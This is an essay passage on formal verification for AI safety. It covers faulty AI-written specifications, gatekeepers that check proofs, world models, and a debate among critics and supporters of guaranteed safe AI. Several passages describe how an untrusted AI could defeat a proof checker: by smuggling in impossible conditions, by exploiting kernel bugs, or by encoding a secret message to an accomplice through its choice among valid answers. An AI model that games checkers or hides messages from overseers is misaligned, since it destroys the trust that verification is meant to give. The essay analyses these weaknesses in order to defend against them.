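Suppose a safety claim is false and 1% of an AI's translations of it accidentally contain a condition that nothing satisfies. The checker will reject every faithful translation, because a false claim has no proof. If the AI keeps trying, it will need about 100 attempts on average to produce a faulty version, which the checker will accept even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive.

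Tolmach and Klaus describe a real case in which researchers asked a translation model, Kimina, to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is impossible and the false step becomes a provable theorem. The researchers found such silent changes in every specially trained translation model they tested, most often in those that were best at translating correct statements.

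Kernel bugs are a more theoretical danger so far. De Moura has warned that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. An AI under pressure to get proofs accepted may not need a kernel bug if it is allowed to write the statement to be proved.

### The program in the proof and the program that runs

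A correct proof can also leave out some of the code that runs. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved among other things that decompressing a compressed file under one gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude then tested it with more than 105 million fuzzing runs and found no memory errors in the verified code but two problems elsewhere.

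The more serious problem was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime reserved n + 24 bytes to store n bytes. A malicious 156-byte file could give the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and the sum then wrapped around to 23, like the payment program's arithmetic in an earlier section. The program could then write far past the end of the space it had reserved. The other problem was in the unverified code that reads archive files, which used the false size without checking it and ran out of memory.

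The gap is wider when an AI describes existing code in a formal language and proves things about the description. Tolmach and Klaus mention a test in which researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a widely used database. Claude's model passed every check, but it was essentially one from the appendix of a well-known paper and had little to do with etcd's code. Leading AI models wrote descriptions that were almost always grammatically correct but matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

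One solution is to use a verified program to translate the code. A less demanding one is to compare the description with the real program on the same inputs, as Anthropic and Theorem did with Claude's Python interpreter. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite parts of the standard Python interpreter in Lean and test each Lean version on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports about Python itself. The tests can miss differences that appear only on rare inputs, where many bugs also occur.

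### Finding mistakes in the statement

The most direct remedy is to keep the statement short and have people read it. This is feasible for a travel budget, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. People can share the work of reading them through libraries such as Mathlib, where experts review each definition before others build on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but expect that doing it badly would cause lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. But careful review is slow, and AI can write new definitions much faster than people can read them.

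Computers can help by searching for counterexamples. A program that tried small numbers would immediately find the zeros in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. But this works only if the statement is false. Kimina's theorem has no counterexample, because no number meets its condition. To catch that error, a checker has to search for a number that meets the condition and become suspicious when none turns up. For complicated conditions, this search can be as hard as finding the proof.

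Testing a specification on cases with known answers also helps. The holiday contract should allow total spending of 1,900 euros and forbid 2,100. Another test is to write a deliberately useless program, such as the image library that returns only blank pictures, and see whether it meets the specification. AI can suggest many such tests, but AI reviewers are not reliable enough to replace people. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Someone also has to know the right answers, which are easy to work out for a budget but much harder for a rule against causing harm.

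## Can real-world harm be written into a specification and a model?

A rule against harm needs a formula that defines harm and a world model that predicts which actions cause it. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that nobody could supply these for the dangers people most want AI to avoid. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made the same case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replied to both, and Steve Omohundro and David Manheim replied to Dickson.

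Both critics dispute proofs about what happens outside the computer, but neither opposes formal verification in general. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a Python testing tool used by about a million developers, welcomes proofs about ordinary software.

### What a proof covered on the way to Mars

Dickson's first objection is that proofs are about symbols. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the computer system that guided the Perseverance rover to the surface of Mars in 2021. The check ruled out design errors for every permitted input, but it didn't cover the physical descent or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, according to an analysis that Dickson cites. Removing that fifth would reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to about 40%.

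Dickson adds that nobody has a proof that a drone can't crash or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money. But some proofs about physical systems do exist. The surgical arm has one, and in 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified parts of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid collisions. All such proofs depend on assumptions about how the physical system behaves. The ACAS X proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to ACAS X's instructions and that nothing breaks.

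Hatfield-Dodds therefore thinks the "guaranteed safe AI" framework only shifts the problem to convincing people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather its supporters spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

### Models that allow for too much

Ammann replies that an inexact model can still support a proof, as long as it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows things that can't. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation*. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature.

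Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 to 8 metres per second every second, depending on the road. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, which gives 25 to 40 metres. A controller that always keeps 40 metres clear is safe on all these roads, so nobody has to know which one the car is on.

On ice, the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second and need 200 metres to stop. If the model leaves out ice, the proof doesn't cover icy roads, but if it assumes ice everywhere, the car has to keep 200 metres clear even on dry roads. The designers can let the car use the shorter distance when a sensor rules out ice, but then the proof also depends on the sensor. Overapproximation therefore removes the need for exact prediction, but somebody still has to know the worst case, and it has to be mild enough for the system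 to be useful.

A rough model can be good enough in practice. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. Its designers used three extra springs to model the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which was the hardest part to simulate. The robot won all its matches against beginners and about half of those against intermediate players, but none against the strongest. However, nobody proved a limit on how far the springs differ from real rubber, so the example doesn't show that anyone can prove such a model sound.

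Omohundro disputes Dickson's claim that the sciences have no complete rules. Physicists already have equations that agree with every experiment under everyday conditions, and engineers have models of bearings, bridges and chips that ultimately rest on those equations. This answers the claim in principle, but Dickson is still right in practice, because nobody could do the calculation needed to turn the laws that govern atoms into a usable model of a human body.

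The social world is even harder to model. Dickson doubts that anyone could model whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people, since that depends on who reads it and what they already believe. Ammann largely concedes this. The approach suits systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, rather than chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

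Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has far too many parameters to verify. Ammann agrees, but replies that the guarantee doesn't have to be about the parameters. A gatekeeper checks what the AI proposes to do, however the AI arrived at it. This answers the objection for actions that pass through a gatekeeper.

### When a probability is enough

Dickson reads the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann replies that a guarantee can be a limit on a probability, as in ARIA's original plan. A proof that a power line's chance of failing in a storm is below one in 10,000 would be very useful.

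A probabilistic guarantee is less useful against an attacker. Suppose a flaw in an electronic lock lets one wrong code in a million open it. A random code will almost never work, but someone who has found the flaw gets in every time. A probability calculated for random inputs doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker has chosen. Dickson points out that Dalrymple and colleagues argue for guarantees because AI systems will face such attackers, and that a DNA synthesiser that makes a weapon 1% of the time would reassure nobody. Probabilistic guarantees therefore answer his objection for storms and worn parts, but for attackers the proof has to cover every input they could choose.

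### Which DNA may a machine make?

Both critics use DNA synthesis as their main example because the proposals contain two very different claims about it. One is that a sequence will harm nobody, and the other is that a machine will never make anything on a particular list.

Establishing the first claim by simulation would require modeling how the sequence affects a body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell with about two billion atoms, which Dickson describes as perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year would require about 10¹⁸ times as much simulated cell time, without counting the greater complexity of human cells or their effects on one another. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists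 don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Ammann suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by modelling whether each of its proteins, paired with each protein on the surface of human cells, could help the virus get in. Each model would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, this would take 90,000 comparisons, which is far less work than simulating a body. Because the test overapproximates harm, it would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

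Ammann accepts that the full plan is too hard for current technology. Even if it worked, proving that a virus can't enter a human cell wouldn't prove that its sequence harms nobody. Dickson notes that someone could insert the DNA into cells directly. A sequence could also encode a toxin, or a virus that destroys crops.

The claim about a list needs no biology at all:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, no stretch of s is on the list L.

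Suppose L contains every 50-letter stretch of the known dangerous genomes. An order of 10,000 letters has 9,951 stretches of that length, and a computer can look them all up in L in a fraction of a second. The proof shows that the machine's program never lets it start work until the comparison has finished without a match. One proof covers every order the machine receives.

Manheim argues that Dickson attacked the harder claim when the proposals also included an easier one, such as synthesisers that provably can't make pathogens on a list. Omohundro likewise says that nobody was proposing an automatic test of which sequences are safe for humans. But Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that design software should release only designs it could prove safe for humans. The critics are right about that claim, but their arguments don't apply to the one about listed pathogens.

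The narrower claim misses a lot, though:

- A new pathogen isn't on the list.
- The genetic code has several spellings for most of the building blocks of proteins. A protein with 300 building blocks and two possible spellings for each could be written in 2³⁰⁰ ways, far too many to list. The machine could translate each order into proteins and compare those instead, but a slightly altered protein might still get through and still be dangerous.
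- A customer could order harmless-looking pieces from several machines and join them together.

Omohundro prefers a list of allowed sequences. The machine would make only those that a biosafety board had approved and signed with a cryptographic key. This would block new and respelled pathogens by default, but it would also block every new medicine until the board approved it. The board would have to judge harm without a formula, and it could miss the danger of combining two sequences it had approved separately. The proof would show that the machine makes only what the board has approved, but people would still have to trust the board's judgement about harm.

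More broadly, Dalrymple hopes that narrow rules will be enough. *Safety First* calls this the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which holds that people may be able to prevent the urgent dangers of AI by ruling out harmful outcomes, without first making AI want everything that humans want. The DNA example partly supports this, because a rule against making listed sequences is easier to write than a definition of human values. But the rule excludes only the harms that somebody thought to list.

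### A designer who wants the bridge to fall

Omohundro points out that people cross about five million bridges with confidence, although no engineer has a perfect model of steel or wind. Engineers follow design rules that have worked for a long time. Omohundro proposes writing these rules in Lean and having an AI prove that its bridge design follows them.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down. Such designs could exist because the rules don't fully describe a safe bridge. A careless engineer might arrive at one by accident, but a powerful AI could search for them much more thoroughly. Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand such an opponent and wants new proofs that cover everything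 an attacker of a given type could do.

Such a proof can fail if the attacker acts below the level that the model describes. Chip designers normally treat memory as a grid of 0s and 1s that changes only when a program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until electrical interference flips bits in neighboring cells. Attackers have used this to steal cryptographic keys. The bits would change even if a proof correctly showed that the program never writes to those cells. Omohundro cites Rowhammer as a reason to build more detailed models of chips, which could rule out this attack. The attack also shows that a model can be incomplete even after engineers have relied on it for years.

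Adding detail doesn't always settle what a model should contain. In 2024, a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Another commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. A proof at the level of atoms would be impossibly long, while a proof based on a circuit diagram would be trivial because circuit diagrams leave out power supply failures. A useful model would lie somewhere in between and include a list of possible failures, and the proof would cover only the failures on that list.

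Ammann's partial remedy for an AI that hides something harmful among acceptable answers is to demand a proof that its answer is the only one that meets the specification. Without that proof, if 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, an untrusted AI can pass a 10-bit secret message to an accomplice by its choice of schedule, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. It could also pick the one schedule with a danger that the model leaves out. If the gatekeeper requires the proof, the AI can only give the one acceptable answer or none, so it can convey at most one bit. But proving uniqueness makes the AI's task much harder, and few practical problems have only one acceptable answer unless people add a rule for choosing between them, such as "the cheapest, and if there is a tie, the first in alphabetical order".

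### One action or the whole computer?

A gatekeeper usually has to judge a single action. The question came up of whether this is easier than proving a whole system secure in the comments on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains an earlier plan by Dalrymple.

A reader named Fabien asked about a modest specification requiring a screen to always show which Python program is running on a computer. An AI could violate it by using a *zero-day*, a security flaw unknown to the software's developers. Fabien asked whether the world model would have to contain every zero-day, and whether people would have to verify all the software and hardware first. If so, Fabien doubted Dalrymple's belief that the whole plan would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

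Another reader answered that the gatekeeper doesn't have to find the flaws. It can reject any action that might exploit one, and developers can penalise the AI for proposing such actions during training, so that it learns to choose simple actions that are easy to verify. Fabien agreed that this seemed easier. The two claims are

whole system: in state s, every possible action does at most an acceptable amount of harm;

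one action: in state s, action a does at most an acceptable amount of harm.

A claim about the whole system implies the claim about one action, so the shortest proof about the action is at most slightly longer than a proof about the system, and it can be far shorter. A proof about writing ten characters to a text file has to follow only the code that handles the write, so a flaw in the video player doesn't matter. A proof about installing a 10,000-line program has to show that the program never exploits a flaw in anything it uses, which could be almost as hard as verifying the whole computer.

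Fabien's remaining doubt was about false alarms. If a task takes 100 actions and the gatekeeper wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones, independently of each other, the AI finishes the task without interruption 0.6% of the time. With a rejection rate of 0.1%, it would do so 90% of the time. Fabien guessed that no existing method came close to the accuracy needed to compete with unguarded systems.

A commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues made the same point, and argued that being conservative "doesn't seem to buy much" because the model still has to tell an attack from safe code. For example, a program might send a remote database a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug. Nothing in the program looks wrong, and the gatekeeper can't prove it harmless without the database's code.

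Judging one action is thus much easier when its effects stay within a small system that the gatekeeper has a full description of, such as the payment ledger in an earlier section. If the gatekeeper can copy a computer exactly, it could even try the action on the copy first, though this takes as long as running the action. Judging one action at a time saves much less work when the effects spread to machines nobody has described.

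### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the state of the world precisely enough to predict what an action will do. How much this matters depends on what happens to small errors over time. If a model of a moving robot adds an error of 1 millimetre at every step, and the proof allows a total error of less than 1 metre, the proof can cover 999 steps.

| What each step does to existing errors | Total error after T steps | Steps until the error reaches 1 metre |
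|---|---|---|
| Doubles them | 2ᵀ − 1 millimetres | 10 |
| Leaves them unchanged | T millimetres | 1,000 |
| Halves them | Always less than 2 millimetres | Never |

Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, derives these three patterns for world models that an AI learns from data. In the first case, an initial error ε grows to about ε·e^(λT), where λ measures how fast errors multiply. It reaches a limit L after about

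T = ln(L/ε)/λ

steps. Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps surprisingly little. If errors double at each step, making the model a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten steps. This is why forecasters can predict eclipses for thousands of years but the weather for only about two weeks.

A proof about a system of the first kind can cover only a short period. If the model allows for every state that fits the measurements, the set of possible states soon grows to include dangerous ones, and the proof fails. A robot whose controller keeps correcting its position is more like the third case, where Dickson's objection is weak.

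A safety rule may also require much less than a prediction. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy never changes, so the energy is an invariant, like the total in the payment program. The energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the centre. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of the centre. A tiny error in the timing could make its exact position impossible to predict after a million swings, but the limit would still hold.

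Wang shows that symmetry can make a learned model easier to check. Suppose a robot on a flat floor behaves the same way whichever direction it faces. If its model has this symmetry built in, testing the model in one direction gives its error in all the others. In one experiment, six symmetries could be combined in 64 ways, and checking the six covered all 64. This shows that the error is the same in every case, but not that it is small. The result also holds only if the world has the same symmetry, which a sloping floor would break.

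When errors do multiply, a system can measure the world again before they get too large. Wang tested this on a simulated chaotic system with 40 variables and a fixed number of measurements. The same model made every forecast, and only the timing of the measurements differed. When a model with the right symmetry set the timing, the error exceeded the limit in a median of 10% of steps. When an ordinary model set it, the median was 63%, because that model overestimated how fast errors grow by a factor of more than three and used up its measurements too early. A gatekeeper that approves a plan for a short time and then measures again works the same way, but this doesn't help with an action that nobody can undo.

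A model often needs to be accurate enough only for one particular decision. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a tiny error can change which of two nearly equal actions looks better, while a huge error about something irrelevant changes nothing. Its rule adopts a new plan only if the plan's predicted advantage is larger than the possible errors in both predictions combined. If a model scores the new plan at 10 and the usual plan at 9, and each score could be wrong by 0.4, the new plan is better by at least 0.2. If each could be wrong by 0.6, the system keeps the usual plan and gathers more evidence.

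The possible error grows with the length of the plan. If the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most p, and each step can earn at most R points, the predicted score of a plan with H steps is wrong by at most

½ · H · (H − 1) · R · p.

The limit grows with the square of the number of steps because a mistake at one step can affect every later step. With R = 1 and p = 1%, it is 0.45 points for 10 steps and 49.5 points for 100, about half the most the longer plan could earn. The growth is quadratic rather than exponential because no step can lose more than R points, however wrong the model is. The formula gives no limit for harm that has no such maximum.

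Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of tasks in which language models had to use software tools correctly. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 63% of tasks by itself, in 51% when it always followed its world model, and in 92% with the rule. So an unreliable world model can be worse than none, and checking when to trust it helps a great deal. But the rule guarantees only that the new plan does better on average than the old one, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that it never does harm. One version also assumes that new decisions resemble the ones used to estimate the model's errors, and an attacker could deliberately make them different.

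### Is this the machine in the proof?

The buyer of a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof still has to check whether the proof describes that particular machine. Dickson argues that the buyer would need the machine's full design and have to take it apart to look for defects and hidden changes. Since parts wear out and people can tamper with them, the inspections would have to continue as long as the machine was in use. Dickson adds that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything.

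In response, Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system. This works fairly well for software. The succinct arguments described in an earlier section can already show that a reply came from a particular model, although they take a lot of computation. But no calculation can show that a sensor is still accurate or that nobody has replaced a pump. Omohundro proposes sealed hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering. This would reduce the number of inspections, but the tamper detector would also have to be trusted. Dickson's objection mostly stands for physical machines, and their upkeep should be counted as part of the effort the proof requires.

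The surroundings also change. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have approved for certain levels of visibility. A learned model may capture the higher rate of collisions in fog. To keep the car safe, engineers also need to know what would happen if the fog thickened while a sensor was failing, and which of their assumptions would then no longer hold. Zou argues that today's world models aren't usually designed to represent this.

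For such cases, the guaranteed safe AI framework includes a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong. The monitor is useful because the guarantee holds only while the model is right. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but told Ammann that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The word "guarantee" does suggest more than a proof whose assumptions might fail without warning.

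Even after a failure, it can be hard to know what to repair. Zhu and colleagues proved that records of what an agent did may never be enough to tell whether its world model was faulty or it made poor use of a good one. The records don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Engineers may have to run new experiments to find out, which can be dangerous when the failure involved people.

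### Competition from systems without proofs

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is that unverified systems will outcompete verified ones. Machine learning is most useful for tasks that nobody knows how to program explicitly, which are also the hardest to specify. Some people hope to avoid the problem by building AI only as a tool that answers questions. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable because a user can turn the tool into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

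Omohundro proposes putting the gatekeeper in the hardware, so that the robot ignores any command without a proof. This works for robots with such hardware, but, as ARIA concluded when it changed course, it doesn't stop people who run an openly available model on equipment without a gatekeeper.

Ammann replies that proofs can cover many valuable jobs, and that people could build a separate verified system for each. Ammann also argues that securing the software that runs power stations and hospitals would make AI much less dangerous, whoever controls the AI. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be great, but doesn't regard it as a plan for making AI itself safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks supporters talk about closed, well-understood systems when asked whether proofs are feasible, and about powerful general AI when asked why proofs matter.

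That criticism is a fair response to the broadest claims of 2023, but less fair to Ammann, who says openly that the method won't produce a safe chatbot. Since the exchange, AI has become far better at finding proofs, but the large examples are in mathematics and software, where people can write down complete definitions. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of biology or society. In 2025, Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration on a real system and was open to being proved wrong by one. ARIA's remaining projects on physical systems could still provide that demonstration.
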